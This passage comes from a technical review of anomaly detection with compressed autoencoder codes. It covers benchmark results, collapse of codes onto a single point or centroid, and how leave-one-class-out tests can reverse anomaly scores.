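Compressing all the angles raised the AUROC by 0.100 on the Mars images and 0.048 on the galaxies, compared with nearest neighbours in the standard code. With about 400 test images of each kind, the standard error of the Mars AUROC is about 0.016, so the Mars gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test images.

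Although the AUROC improved, the share of missed anomalies fell only slightly on Mars, from 66% to 62%, and rose on the galaxies, from 77% to 80%. The plain autoencoder missed the fewest odd galaxies. The AUROC covers all thresholds, including those that reject a third or half of the normal images, and the improvement seems to come mostly from that range. An engineer who can tolerate only 5% false alarms would gain almost nothing.

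Histograms of the galaxy scores fit this. In the uncompressed code, no two normal galaxies were closer than about 5 units, because they had so much space to spread into. After compression, many normal scores were close to zero and the anomalies formed a long tail. But the threshold that passed 95% of normal galaxies flagged only a fifth of the anomalies.

The galaxy comparison is cleaner than the Mars one because both codes had 256 numbers. On Mars, the figure captions give 768 numbers for the standard code and 256 for the compressed one, so the smaller code may account for part of the gain. Compressing only the first angle achieved about half of the AUROC gain on Mars and two thirds of it on the galaxies. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gain depends on reducing volume, since compressing all the angles reduces the volume much more.

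The method requires a trainable encoder, so it can't be used directly with a frozen tokenizer. Training also slows as codes get longer. With 200 numbers per code, each pass through the data took 32% longer than for a standard variational autoencoder. The group measured training speed only up to 800 numbers, while a video tokenizer's code has thousands.

### One region for each class

The results on CIFAR-10 photographs look better, but there the encoder also learned from class labels. It gathered the codes of each of the ten classes around a separate axis. The anomalies came either from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10, or from five very different image collections, such as house numbers and textures.

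| Detector | Five collections, AUROC | Five collections, missed | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, published figures | 0.946 | 29% | 0.879 | 58% |
| Nearest neighbours, the group's own version | 0.599 | 90% | 0.615 | 90% |
| First angle compressed | 0.798 | 55% | 0.774 | 61% |
| All angles compressed | 0.918 | 20% | 0.895 | 23% |

Compressing all the angles missed far fewer anomalies than the nearest-neighbour method did in its published results, but the group could not reproduce those results. Their own version of that method, which used the same network as their encoder, did only a little better than chance. They suggest that the original work used other enhancements or a different architecture. The first and last rows therefore differ in much more than compression, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

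The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they differ only in the number of compressed angles. Compressing all of them helped a lot. A harder test used ten ImageNet classes as normal data and a similar class for each as anomalies, such as mosques for churches and Welsh springer spaniels for English ones. On this test, the AUROC rose only from 0.664 to 0.683, and the detector still missed 79% of the anomalies.

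### When anomalies land in the same place

The main risk is that the encoder sends anomalies to the same region as normal data. Detectors without a decoder are especially prone to this. Deep SVDD, which *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) reviews, trains a network to place normal codes inside a small sphere and flags inputs whose codes fall outside. The network can meet this training goal perfectly while ignoring its input. If all the weights are zero and the last layer's bias equals the centre of the sphere, every input lands on the centre, including anomalies. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* calls preventing such a constant mapping a recurring question for these methods.

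A common precaution is to leave out the bias terms and choose a centre that zero weights cannot produce. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) warns that omitting the biases may make the features worse. It proposes also training the network to predict randomly assigned labels, which cannot be done from a constant code.

A reconstruction loss penalizes a constant code, but it does not keep anomalies out of the normal region. When Ascárate and colleagues increased the compression, the scores of normal and odd galaxies merged into a single peak. When they reduced it, both groups spread out. The method works only between these extremes, and without labelled anomalies there is no direct way to find the right strength. Ascárate and colleagues chose their settings with a grid search, so their results are optimistic if that search used the test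 anomalies.

They suggest looking for the strength at which the cosines between codes vary the most, which requires only normal data. This is sensible, but score histograms for three strengths on one dataset are too little evidence that it finds the best setting.

Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz (2026) studied collapse in more detail in *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection*. They used a variational autoencoder to detect attacks on computers and trained it on new kinds of normal activity one after another. Its four-dimensional code space contained eight movable points, called centroids. One loss pulled each code towards its nearest centroid and another pushed the centroids apart, which was intended to give each kind of activity its own region.

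Instead, 98% to 100% of the codes for each task clustered around a single centroid. The losses allow this because each code only has to be close to some centroid, and the seven unused centroids can be far from one another without having any codes near them.

Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz then compared two scores, distance to the nearest centroid and reconstruction error, using the same training for both. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over three runs. This area summarizes what share of flagged inputs are real attacks as the threshold falls. Random scoring would give an area equal to the share of attacks in the test data, so figures for different datasets are not comparable.

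| Dataset | How many times tighter the codes became | Error, no centroids | Error, with centroids | Distance to centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADFA-LD (system calls) | 461–606 | 0.151 | 0.187 | 0.159 |
| NSL-KDD (network connections) | 28–50 | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.780 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network connections) | 4–11 | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.950 |

Distance did worse than reconstruction error on the two datasets where the codes collapsed most tightly, and its results varied about four to seven times as much between runs. On the third dataset, where the codes stayed more spread out, distance did better. Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz conclude that distance loses its signal when the code collapses, while reconstruction error keeps some because it still compares the output with the real input.

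Tightness alone cannot be the cause, though, because the codes' ranking would not change if they all moved 500 times closer to the centroid. Distance becomes less useful for detecting anomalies only if anomalous codes move inward by a larger factor than normal codes, and the study did not measure the two groups separately. Other explanations also remain possible because the study used only three datasets and measured the collapse in single runs.

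The second half of the conclusion is easier to explain. If every code equals the same point $c$, the decoder $f$ always gives the same output, and the reconstruction error becomes

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{n}\lVert x - f(c)\rVert^2 .$$

Training makes $f(c)$ the average normal input, so the score is the squared distance from that average. This score can still reveal an unusual input, but the autoencoder adds little to it. A nearly constant code, like a very narrow bottleneck, also passes little information about an anomaly to the decoder. That might be why the centroids improved reconstruction error on ADFA-LD, a result that Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz don't explain.

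Evidence from image classifiers is mixed on whether tighter clusters help. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with tighter class clusters were better at detecting anomalies (a correlation of 0.77) but less useful for recognizing new classes (−0.60). Since the layers also differ in depth, tightness may not fully explain these results.

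*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) found the opposite for detection. Adding a loss that tightens the clusters of a CIFAR-10 classifier lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. The difference is small, and part of the detector was trained on house numbers, which were also one of the three kinds of test anomaly. Both studies used class labels, so they are only indirect evidence about a single region of unlabelled normal data.

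### Tests that can reverse a score

Researchers often test such methods on a labelled image collection, treating nine of its ten classes as normal and the tenth as the anomaly. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) warn that the direction of an anomaly score can then depend on which class they leave out.

Suppose most of the normal photographs have cluttered backgrounds, but some show a plain sky. Plain images resemble one another, so they tend to have close neighbours. If the left-out class is birds in the sky, its images may get lower anomaly scores than most normal ones, and the AUROC falls below 0.5. If the left-out class is cluttered street scenes, the AUROC may be well above 0.5. Reversing the score would raise the first AUROC above 0.5 but push the second below it.

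The group measured class overlap as the share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. With ten equally large classes, random neighbours would give 90%. The group then left out each class in turn and tried three standard scores, giving 30 AUROCs for each row of the table.

| Images | Representation | Neighbours from other classes | AUROCs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Pixels | 24% | 3% |
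| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Codes | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 76% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Codes | 79% | 50% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | Pixels | 78% | 43% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | Codes | 84% | 50% |

For the photographs, the scores were inverted about half the time. The overlap measure separates the photographs from the clothing, but it does not fully predict inversions. For clothing, the codes had slightly less overlap than the pixels but many more inversions.

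The critique is convenient for the group making it, because their January paper reports averages of about 0.5 at best on this kind of CIFAR-10 test. But it does not depend on their method, since the inversions also appear with raw pixels, without any trained model.

An average AUROC from such a test can hide opposite results, because 0.3 for one class and 0.7 for another average to 0.5. Comparisons between detectors should report the AUROC for each class and specify beforehand whether a high or low score indicates an anomaly. If the classes overlap heavily, a higher average may only mean that a method suits the particular classes in that dataset. Compressing the normal region could likewise raise the AUROC for one left-out class and lower it for another.

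The warning does not apply to every inverted result. The accuracy of 0.95 from nearest codes suggests that digits overlap much less than photographs do. When Yoon and colleagues left out the 1s, normalized training corrected the plain autoencoder's inverted ranking, so the detector was mainly at fault in that case.

The critique also does not cover tests that take anomalies from another collection, as in the CIFAR-10 results above. Ascarate and colleagues separately object that the collections in those tests differ so much that most methods detect the anomalies almost perfectly. The low errors on house numbers among photographs show that this is not always true. The Mars and galaxy images avoid both problems because people labelled the anomalies as unusual in their own right. For the inspection robot, the equivalent would be real views spoiled by glare or blur. Leaving out one type of gauge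 and calling it the anomaly would mostly measure how much that gauge looks like the others.
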